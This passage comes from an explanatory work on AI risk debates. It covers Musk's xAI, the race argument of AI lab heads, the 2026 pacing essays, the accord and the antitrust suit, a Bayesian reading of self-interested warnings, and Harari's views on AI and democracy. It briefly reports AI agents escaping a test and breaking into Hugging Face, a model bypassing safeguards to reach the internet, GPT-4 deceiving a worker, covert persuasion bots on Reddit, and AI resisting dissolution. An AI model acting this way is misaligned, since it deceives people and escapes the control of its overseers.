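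Musk also had a theory of how xAI would be safer. In 2023 he said he wanted a "maximum truth-seeking" AI, which would be unlikely to wipe out humanity because people are an interesting part of the universe it was trying to understand. The theory is weak. Scientists find mice interesting but still experiment on them and kill them. More importantly, the theory assumes that engineers can reliably make a machine curious, which would require them to have solved the alignment problem. In December 2026 Musk told the magazine Tablet that he wanted to "imbue AI with" American values such as freedom of thought, and that superintelligence would probably seem "somewhat godlike", according to Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026). His hope of giving AI these values also assumes that engineers can reliably instil the traits they choose.

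The defence also depends on xAI being more careful than the companies it was meant to counterbalance. If it is less careful, the race argument implies that it should not be in the race. The grades from FLI and SaferAI, the missing safety report and the image scandal all suggest that it has been less careful than OpenAI and Anthropic. Musk's defenders can correctly reply that Grok's worst failures were offensive rather than catastrophic, and that he has never claimed rude chatbots were the danger. But if a company skips easy precautions, there is little reason to trust it to take more demanding ones.

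Musk's fear may still be sincere. He has repeated it for twelve years, often when it did not help him sell anything. In October 2026 he wrote, without offering evidence that such systems exist, that "super persuasive super intelligences" would overwhelm many people and that "I might be one of them", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026). In December, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that he listed AI with natural disasters and world war as something that could bring humanity to the edge of extinction. He has also become more flippant. Asked about people's fears at a conference in September, he joked that we are all going to die anyway, according to TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* (2026). Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could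 not make sense of his latest reason why his company had to build powerful AI before others did.

Musk's claim that nobody would listen is also getting harder to defend. After the US midterm elections in November 2026, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Three and a half years earlier, Musk had signed a letter asking for a pause. Rediff's *Brave new world* (2026) reported that he replied to her, "It's a Brave New World", which takes no position on either proposal. He had just spent around $250 million supporting Republican candidates for Congress, no doubt for many reasons besides AI.

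## Why do heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while building AI?

Many people who run AI laboratories share Musk's defence that a worried person does more good inside the race than outside it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft have all said that AI could go catastrophically wrong, and all four have kept building it. Many critics think the warnings are advertising, or a way to obtain laws that suit the company. For years people mostly guessed at the motives, because company heads seldom gave anything up. In the autumn of 2026, two of the companies slowed down, or said they had.

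### What the four have said

In February 2015, months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more likely to strike but less likely to kill everyone. In May 2023 he suggested to a US Senate committee that a new agency license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". By the end of 2026 he was asking for limits again.

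Amodei led research at OpenAI before leaving to found Anthropic with several colleagues. In 2023 he put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that he believed deeply in people's ability to prevail. He also warned, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", and doubted that its institutions were ready. That June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared governments to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

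Hassabis has been less dramatic. In 2023 he said the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change, and suggested an international body modelled on the UN's climate panel. In 2025 he declined to give a probability of doom but thought it was above zero and probably not negligible.

Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its AI division. His 2023 book *The Coming Wave* is about whether people can contain powerful technologies. Yet that September he told an interviewer that talk of existential risk had been a "completely bonkers distraction" from practical problems such as privacy and bias. By late 2025 Microsoft was pursuing superintelligence, and he said the company would stop developing any system that might escape its control.

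### The race argument

Someone can believe all this and keep building by accepting the race argument, which Altman had put to Musk in his email of May 2015. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI, whatever any one company does.
2. How well this turns out depends on how careful the leading builders are.
3. We would be more careful than whoever would lead without us.
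4. Our joining will not hurry the others so much that the harm outweighs the good our care does.

So we should build it, and try to stay near the front.

The first premise is plausible for one company acting alone, but much less plausible for all the companies together or for governments. The laboratory heads who now want a coordinated slowdown must think so too. The third premise is hard for anyone to judge about themselves, but outsiders can check it, as they have for xAI.

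The fourth premise is the weakest, because past experience is evidence against it. Worry about Google led to the founding of OpenAI. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace then left to found Anthropic, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The same argument also led to Musk's xAI, so it has now produced three more companies at or near the front.

Amodei (2026) concedes part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that a leading company can pull the others towards better practice, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He calls his strategy a "race to the top", and says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. For example, he says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies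 take much more interest in the practice.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who is very worried about AI, likes the mechanism but doubts that it justifies being in front. Amodei admits in a footnote that it also works, though less powerfully, for a company that is behind. Mowshowitz also points out that job candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

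Politicians and companies make the same argument about countries. Lawfare quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz saying that America must beat China by out-innovating it, not by regulating, and the Democrat Chuck Schumer warning that a country behind on AI would fall behind in everything. Anthropic has published a paper whose main claim is that democracies must lead in AI.

Even if that is right, it isn't much of a reason to reject safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has a tenfold advantage in computing power and that the main safety proposals would cost perhaps 1 to 2 per cent. These figures are rough and don't cover a one-sided pause, but the gap between them is large enough that the argument would hold even if they were quite inaccurate.

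### Three explanations and what they predict

If the company heads sincerely believe their warnings, they are likely to have given those warnings before they had anything to sell, and to sometimes give up money when the danger seems to grow. They may still keep building, because someone who accepts the race argument has a reason to continue. Building AI while warning about it is therefore poor evidence of bad faith.

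The marketing explanation is that company heads warn of catastrophe because it makes their product seem powerful. If so, the warnings should require little sacrifice from the companies and cluster around funding rounds and share sales. Quartz read Amodei's January essay as partly a "positioning statement" in which the head of a leading laboratory describes his own industry as the most important force in the world.

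The third explanation is regulatory capture, in which established firms shape regulation to protect themselves from competitors. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation. Companies seeking capture can be expected to favour rules that smaller competitors find hard to meet, support a single national law that overrides stricter state ones, and try to limit their liability in court.

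One person can have all three motives, and the motives can influence each other. A founder who finds it convenient to believe that the world is safer with his company in the lead may sincerely believe it.

### September 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, because a company that did so alone would lose ground to less cautious competitors.

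On 12 September, days after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that spread very widely, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress now. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

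He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, China above all.

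Amodei did not join the calls for a pause in 2023, and he explained why he had changed his mind. He wrote that the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling dangerous ones, and compared studying them to trying to study human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He thought there was now plenty to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a decent answer, but it leaves out the time a pause would have given governments, which had no rules in place when the models became dangerous.

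Amodei's proposal on China was the least settled part of his call to pace AI development. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible so that they could slow down. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compared this with a mathematical model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and FLI. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to catch up. The country behind stops sprinting if it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but cutting its chip supply does not stop it. The newspaper also noted that satellites can count missiles, but nobody outside a data centre can see whether an AI there is training its own successor.

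Amodei's competitors quickly agreed with him. Altman said "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk and Hassabis expressed support. Three days later, Altman added that pacing did not mean stopping and that OpenAI would not wait for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*).

President Trump posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He also asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. That was a reasonable question about the leaders' motives, but it doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Vice President JD Vance's reply to the companies was "If you're building Frankenstein, stop", as reported in The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*.

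The conservative magazine National Review, also quoted in The Week, was "suspicious of early movers who call for government regulation" and thought Amodei and Altman would benefit if the government turned their companies into something like utilities. The Financial Times, by contrast, argued that the world should listen when people who have been competing so hard say it is time to back off. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but he noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he did not want the industry to regulate itself. Chinese state media saw an attempt to hold China back.

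On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make their subscriptions worth less. The complaint drew on the companies' own public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei had written that the government might need to issue a "narrow waiver" of competition law for some safety conversations, and Altman had said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Nick Rowley, also took the danger seriously, saying AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies controlled its safety (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

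The lawsuit is hard to reconcile with the marketing explanation. If the companies were only advertising, they held nothing back and their subscribers lost nothing.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so Trump and the companies gave up little by signing. In under three weeks Trump had gone from calling the danger a hoax to sponsoring a mild version of Amodei's first step.

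### From the accord to December

OpenAI had meanwhile halted training of its most capable models after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Anthropic went ahead with its share sale, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and began trading on 19 November.

Eleven days later Amodei published his second essay. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. It would also wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on more capable ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that this wait might get longer. Amodei wanted the law to go much further, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists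 proposals including mandatory testing, powers for regulators to block training or release, and a wait of 60 to 90 days.

A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a shorter essay. They wrote that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding, so laboratories should limit how far superintelligence can surpass people and raise the limit as safety methods improve. As Reece (2026) notes in *Today's AI safety posts*, Amodei worries about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worry about how much smarter than people it gets.

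According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI proposed a limit on how far AI can surpass people, measured partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had admitted that the score is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The essay proposing the limit named no one to check compliance and set no penalty for breaking it.

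In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), who shares the worry about catastrophe, was not impressed. He had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the November essay, he thought slowing to 85 was a more accurate comparison.

### What the companies gave up

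Essays, signatures and speeches require little sacrifice, and people with any of the three motives would produce them. The companies' losses, and which of those losses they could have avoided, are more useful evidence of motive.

The halt at OpenAI probably hurt the company, and OpenAI says it did. But a company whose model has just escaped its safeguards has to stop and fix them whether or not it believes AI could cause human extinction, so the halt is weak evidence of that belief. The weeks in 2026 when Anthropic's two newest models were unavailable are even weaker evidence, because the company was complying with US export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals.

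Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence, since Amodei says no incident forced it. He called it substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. However, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives several reasons for doubt. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, listing it among the risks in the October prospectus for its share sale. It also kept releasing products, with new models in late September and early November. Still, a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal penalties, so Anthropic probably did move the date.

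WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, adds that the nonprofit METR, which had inspected Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, Anthropic would still make far more progress in a year with six weeks lost than it did the year before. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay. An index provider was adding the stock that day, which forces some funds to buy, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the delay. But investors did not seem to mind the delay, which makes it weak evidence against the marketing explanation.

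Anthropic gave up more earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei wrote that the company probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead as a result. He has a stake in that claim, but Anthropic did wait, and it got less publicity from the wait than from the six weeks.

Belief and competition conflict most visibly in the 14-day wait. Amodei thinks the law should require at least 60 days, but his company will wait only two weeks on its own. A cynic will conclude that he wants his competitors to slow down more than he is willing to, but a sincere person in his position would do the same, because a company that waited longer than its competitors would fall behind.

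The companies differ more in their lobbying than on pauses. In 2023, a month after Altman asked senators to create a licensing agency, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to keep its general-purpose models out of the strictest category of the AI Act. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill that Musk supported. Anthropic secured amendments that weakened the bill, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Brockman has been a major donor to a political fund that campaigns against strict AI laws, while Anthropic has given $20 million to a group on the other side.

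OpenAI has often resisted rules, so its record looks less like regulatory capture than like that of a firm whose warnings had little consequence for it until recently. Anthropic is the better candidate for capture, because it wants regulation and can afford it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would stifle newcomers and that the evaluators Amodei favours are not independent. It reports that the evaluator METR receives money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Amodei's sister. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years as an evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

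A rule requiring evaluation on that scale would keep small companies out. But Amodei's proposed law would apply only to the leading companies, let states pass stricter laws, and leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A firm seeking protection would normally ask for a law that blocks stricter state laws and shields it from that liability.

The marketing explanation also fits the dates poorly. Altman wrote his blog post before OpenAI existed, and Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, about five years before Anthropic. Marketing may well explain how loudly and when they warn now, but not why they started. It also doesn't explain why Suleyman dismissed the subject as a distraction in 2023, when he was selling AI.

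On this evidence, Altman and Amodei probably believe in the danger. Their interests have had more effect on the remedies they propose, since neither has suggested one in which his own company gives up its leading position.

### What a warning is worth

A sincere speaker can be wrong, so a listener still has to decide how far to trust the warning. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how the speaker's self-interest should affect that trust. Suppose, for illustration, that a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the danger is serious, so that it is serious in 20 of 100 possible worlds. How much the warning should change the listener's belief depends on how likely the speaker would be to warn in those 20 worlds compared with the other 80.

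| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is serious | Chance of warning if it is not | Worlds with a warning: serious / not | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 0.6 | 0.1 | 12 / 8 | 60% |
| Seller of AI | 0.6 | 0.4 | 12 / 32 | about 27% |
| Celebrity who repeats warnings either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 18 / 72 | 20% |

The expert warns in 12 of the worlds where the danger is serious and in 8 of the others, so a listener who hears the warning is in a serious world 12 times out of 20. The seller is just as likely as the expert to warn when the danger is real, but the seller's warning is weaker evidence because the seller would so often give it anyway. It is still some evidence, so "they only say that to sell it" is a reason to give the warning less weight, not to ignore it. The celebrity's warning provides no information, however many people hear it.

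Most of the dispute over whether the warnings are marketing is about the 0.4 probability that a seller would give a false warning. A drug company would hardly expect to sell more of a drug by calling it a threat to humanity. If warnings drive away AI companies' customers too, a seller would seldom give a false one, and the figure should be nearer the expert's 0.1. But AI customers are paying for the same power that makes AI frightening, so 0.4 is not absurd.

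A warning is also stronger evidence when the seller gives something up. Suppose a seller would both warn and hold back a profitable product with probability 0.3 if the danger is serious and 0.05 if it is not. Belief that the danger is serious then rises to 60 per cent, as high as for the independent expert. So it matters whether the six weeks really cost Anthropic anything. A second expert who reached the same view separately would raise belief from 60 to 90 per cent, but one who only repeated the first would leave it at 60.

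This discount applies to testimony but not to arguments, because a premise is no truer or falser for coming from someone with shares in the outcome. When Amodei says that more capable agents behaving like the Hugging Face swarm could do catastrophic damage, readers can look at METR's published investigation of the attack and at independent measurements of how fast AI is improving, and decide whether the conclusion follows. When he says this might happen within six to twelve months, he is asking readers to trust his judgement, so the discount applies. It also applies to his assurance in November that the right choices can make the risks very small, which Mowshowitz complains he asserts rather than argues.

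A speaker's interests affect which arguments they bother to make. Amodei has argued at length for building AI carefully, but the head of an AI company is unlikely to put as much work into the case for not building it. Even a reader who found all his arguments sound would need to turn to other people for that case.

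## How did Yuval Noah Harari make AI a question of culture and democracy?

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari does not sell AI, and he argues against building superintelligence. He became famous for *Sapiens*, a history of humankind. At Davos in January 2026, the moderator credited him with selling over 50 million books, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He is also a research fellow at CSER, the Cambridge centre that Hawking advised, which connects him to many of the people who warned about AI earlier.

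Hawking and Sam Harris worried about machines whose goals conflict with ours, whereas Harari worried about machines that are good with words. He argued that people hold societies together by talking, so a machine could wreck a democracy by taking over the conversation, without physically harming anyone.

Some scientists distrusted Harari before he wrote about chatbots. In 2022 the neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan accused him in the magazine *Current Affairs* of sacrificing science for sensationalism. His case about AI relies more on history than on science, but her complaint is still relevant because he often states forecasts in the present tense. In 2026, for instance, he said that AIs "are taking over the financial system".

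### Money, law and scripture

In *Sapiens*, Harari argued that humans came to dominate the planet because shared stories let large numbers of strangers cooperate. In April 2023 he applied this idea to chatbots in an Economist essay, *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, in which the operating system is language. He wrote that people created human rights by telling stories and writing laws, rather than being born with them written in their DNA. Banknotes are coloured paper, and most money is not paper at all, so Harari thought that money's value comes from what bankers and finance ministers tell us about it.

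Until now, people had created every such story. Harari pointed to QAnon, an American conspiracy movement whose followers study anonymous online posts as scripture. As far as he knew, people wrote all the posts and bots only helped spread them. He thought a future sect might revere texts that no person had written.

The ability to write does not necessarily bring power. People trust money partly because governments accept it for taxes and courts enforce debts. Writing a law is easier than passing one, and many people have written scriptures that never gained followers. At Davos, Harari said that soldiers can wield weapons, but someone must first use words to convince thousands of strangers to form an army. That is a fair reply, but it makes his argument depend on whether machines can persuade people.

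Harari expected AI to influence people partly through intimacy. His example was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job in 2022 after claiming publicly that one of the company's chatbots was conscious. Harari thought the claim was probably false, but he reasoned that if a chatbot could inspire enough loyalty for a man to risk a well-paid job, it might also change how people vote. Lemoine was one unusual man, though, and nobody had set out to influence him.

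Harari's argument ends with democracy, which he describes as a conversation. In an essay abridged in ISPR's *Why we should ban AI that pretends to be human* (2024), he argued that people who debate politics with a bot "lose twice", because they cannot persuade it and everything they reveal about themselves helps it sharpen its arguments. If enough of the participants are bots, citizens are no longer working anything out with one another, even if elections go on as usual.

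Harari's 2024 history of information, *Nexus*, explains why he does not expect the truth to win by itself. In Noema's *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he said that people in places like Silicon Valley often hold a "naïve view of information", which equates information with truth. But fiction is easy to produce and can be as simple and flattering as its writers like, whereas finding the truth takes work. Witch-hunting manuals were among the first best sellers after Gutenberg introduced printing to Europe. In Harari's account, societies did better when they built institutions that look for their own mistakes, such as courts, scientific journals and a free press. He fears that AI could help a government silence these institutions, or bury them in so much invented material that nobody trusts anything.

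Reviewers liked the warnings more than the history. Dennis Duncan of The New York Times, whose review is in Picciano's *New Book*, called *Nexus* "anything but brief" but found the second half entertaining and frightening. Robinson, in *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, objected that AI only simulates thought. This matters little to Harari's argument, which only requires a machine to produce sentences people believe, whether or not it understands them. Harari also says there is "zero evidence" that AIs can feel anything.

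### "The AI Dilemma"

Harari wrote his first essay on chatbots with Tristan Harris, who once worked on design ethics at Google, and the designer Aza Raskin. Harris and Raskin had founded the Center for Humane Technology, and many people knew them from *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix film about social media. On 9 March 2023 they gave a talk in San Francisco called "The AI Dilemma", which spread widely online. They said that a powerful new technology starts a race, which ends badly unless somebody coordinates it.

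They also called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI. Companies tuned simple programs to show people posts that would hold their attention, and society suffered. Chatbots were the second contact, and the companies had the same incentives. You On AI Encyclopedia's *The AI Dilemma* notes that critics challenged some technical claims but that the argument about incentives remained influential.

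Two weeks later, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) brought this framing to The New York Times. It asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half of its engineers thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a crash. The figures came from a survey of AI researchers, but far fewer than the 700 people the essay mentioned had answered that question. The survey asked about human extinction or permanent disempowerment, while the essay was mostly about language, elections and "a curtain of illusions". Researchers' fears of extinction are not evidence that chatbots will ruin elections, so the opening made readers anxious without supporting the essay's main argument.

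They also wrote that the programs behind social media had "unraveled democracy". Researchers working with Meta had tested part of this idea during the 2020 American election by showing thousands of Facebook and Instagram users posts in order of time instead of their usual feeds. After three months, the researchers found no measurable change in political polarisation. The experiment was short, and Meta's involvement is a reason for some caution, but the result suggests that the feed itself did less damage during "first contact" than the three writers believed.

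The essay came out two days after FLI's letter calling for a pause, which Harari had signed. Harari and his colleagues asked for time to modernise "19th-century institutions" before people came to depend on AI, a less precise request than the letter's. They answered the argument about China by saying that releasing uncontrolled AI could be the reason the West lost. That would be true if chatbots did free societies more harm than good, which the essay was trying to establish.

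### Counterfeit people

In the Economist essay that Bownds (2023) reproduced, Harari proposed a law requiring AI to disclose that it is AI, because if he could not tell whether he was talking to a person, "that's the end of democracy". In an essay adapted from *Nexus* and posted in Picciano's *What Happens When the Bots (and AI) Compete for Your Love?*, he asked democracies to ban bots that pose as people, but he would still let AI join conversations in classrooms and clinics if it identified itself. He expected complaints about free speech and replied that free speech is a right for humans.

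The American philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett made a similar demand in The Atlantic in May 2023. He called these systems "counterfeit people" and compared them to counterfeit money. Governments punish forgers harshly because an economy cannot work if nobody trusts the notes. Dennett thought counterfeit people were more dangerous, because citizens who cannot tell whom they are dealing with cannot make free and informed choices. He also thought people would find it hard to protect themselves, since they instinctively treat anything that talks sensibly as a person.

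Dennett wanted to punish people who pass on counterfeits as well as those who make them. He also wanted companies to put hidden marks in AI output, like the pattern on banknotes that stops photocopiers from copying them. Marking text is harder because anyone can rewrite a marked passage or use a freely available model that adds no mark. Disclosure is easier to require, and some governments already require it. A California law that took effect in 2019 forbids using disguised bots to sell things or win votes, and the EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI unless it is obvious. Foreign propagandists will ignore such rules, though honest companies will mostly obey them.

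Disclosure may also protect people less than Harari hopes. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford showed about 1,600 Americans messages on public policy and told some of them that AI had written the text. Most believed the label, but the messages changed their opinions as much as unlabeled ones did. A rule like Harari's would still keep people from unknowingly confiding in a bot or mistaking a large number of bots for a crowd of people.

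Harari also proposed an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration to check new technology before release. Pierre Lemieux, in Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence*, called it a "tragic illusion" to expect the state to protect people from robots, since the state might use robots against people who disobey. His objection applies to an agency that decides which AI people may use, but much less to a rule about labels. Harari wrote a good deal about digital dictatorship in *Nexus*, so he should have found the objection harder to dismiss than most people would.

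### Can chatbots change people's minds?

In *Nexus*, Harari cites an experiment, published in 2023 by Giovanni Spitale and colleagues, in which almost 700 people judged short posts written by other people or by OpenAI's GPT-3. They spotted roughly nine in ten of the false posts, doing only slightly worse with the AI's, and were better at recognising true posts when the AI had written them. Philosophy Now exaggerates the difference when it retells the experiment as one in which people saw through human disinformation but fell for the AI's.

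Later studies support him better. In a study published in 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given some personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human in 64 per cent of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those details it did about as well as a human. In December 2025 another team reported in *Nature* that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris had moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. The shift was small, but several times larger than researchers had measured for campaign advertisements.

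The biggest study, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science* the same month, partly contradicts Harari's account of how machines persuade. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed politics with 19 AI models. Tailoring the conversation to the person made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive. They persuaded people best by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Harari was right to worry about truth, but the chatbots persuaded people in these short conversations without the intimacy he feared. Intimacy might matter more with a companion that someone talks to every night for a year, but no experiment of this kind has tested that.

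Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. In the week *Nexus* came out, Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that a short conversation with GPT-4 had reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. A chatbot's effect on public debate therefore depends heavily on who runs it and what they ask it to do.

Experimenters pay people to sit through these conversations, which a campaign cannot easily do. As a reader commented on Lemieux's article in 2023, "Attention is scarce, not text." Researchers at Yale estimated in 2025 that chatbots might win a vote somewhat more cheaply than ordinary campaigning, but that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand. This may help explain why there was no clear evidence that AI had swayed the 2024 American election, which Harari had asked readers to worry about. Meta said that AI content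 made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated in that year's major elections, though the company had an interest in reporting a low figure.

The closest thing to a real-world test of counterfeit people was an experiment that became an ethical scandal. From late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, using bots that posed as a trauma counsellor, among others. In a draft paper, the researchers claimed that the bots changed minds several times as often as human commenters did, but they dropped plans to publish it after the forum's moderators protested, so the figure has not been peer reviewed. In January 2026, a group that included Bostrom and the Nobel-winning journalist Maria Ressa warned in *Science* that swarms of such personas could fake public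 agreement. This was a forecast, but the Reddit experiment suggests that the basic deception already works.

### Companies without people

By 2026 Harari was talking less about text and more about machines that act. At Davos he said, "AI is a knife that can decide by itself whether to cut salad" or commit murder. He compared AIs to immigrants who would take jobs, change the local culture and stay loyal to a corporation or government abroad, probably in China or the United States. He asked whether countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, able to own property and sue in court. Corporations already have this status, as do some rivers in New Zealand and certain gods in India, but humans make the decisions for all of them.

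Critics think he overstates how independently machines act. *Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong*, from the company Electe's newsletter, argues that he "misplaces the agency". His examples often give critics grounds for this. At Davos he told the audience that AIs had coined their own word for humans, "the watchers", which he had heard about only that day. He has also emphasized a test in which GPT-4 lied to an online worker to get past a check for robots. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reviewed the testers' notes in 2023 and found that people had prompted and helped the model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are much better evidence for his view than either story.

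In June 2026, President Javier Milei of Argentina wrote in the Financial Times that his country would create "non-human corporations", which AI agents would run with limited liability. Harari opposed the plan in the same newspaper. His main objection was that a court can jail a human executive who breaks the law but cannot jail an AI, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*. La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei* (2026) reports that he also expected such companies to become experts in legal loopholes.

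Milei answered that courts already punish companies by fining or dissolving them, and he wrote that bankruptcy and confiscation could deter an AI that values its survival or its resources. But Omohundro and Hawking feared this kind of AI, because it would also have a reason to resist the people trying to dissolve it. Milei's stronger point was that AI-run businesses may appear whether or not the law recognises them, and that regulators would find unrecognised ones harder to control. Harari's ban would have to address this, for example by making a named person liable for whatever each agent does.

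Other critics doubted that human managers are much of a safeguard. The Irish Times' *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) noted that people ran the Dutch East India Company when it slaughtered the population of the Banda Islands for resisting its trade demands. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* objected to American state bills that would rule out AI personhood while scientists still disagree about whether AI could be conscious. But Harari's case doesn't depend on consciousness. He says AIs are "obviously not persons" and opposes giving them legal powers because nobody would supervise how they used them.

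### "The cows of the future"

Harari now most fears what he calls "collective dementia". In an interview reported in Business Today's *Sapiens author warns*, he said people evolved in the forest and find offices unnatural, whereas AIs are "bureaucratic natives". They might build financial and legal systems that no human understands. A cow can see the farmer but has no idea that the bond market governs its life, and Harari thinks people could be in the same position within 10 or 20 years.

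Most people already don't understand the bond market, and even many bankers misunderstood the mortgage securities behind the crash of 2008. A system that no one could explain even after an inquiry would be new. That could happen gradually, with people still signing the documents. As a military example, Harari told The Economist that humans still pull the trigger but AI increasingly chooses the targets, according to Antena 3's *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial*.

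Harari repeated the comparison with cows in a conversation with Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, published in November 2026 as The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance*. Microsoft hosts the magazine and is itself pursuing superintelligence, while Harari opposes a race towards it. According to *Distrugerea omenirii de către AI*, he contrasted the physical destruction that nuclear weapons cause with the possibility that people might destroy themselves mentally through AI.

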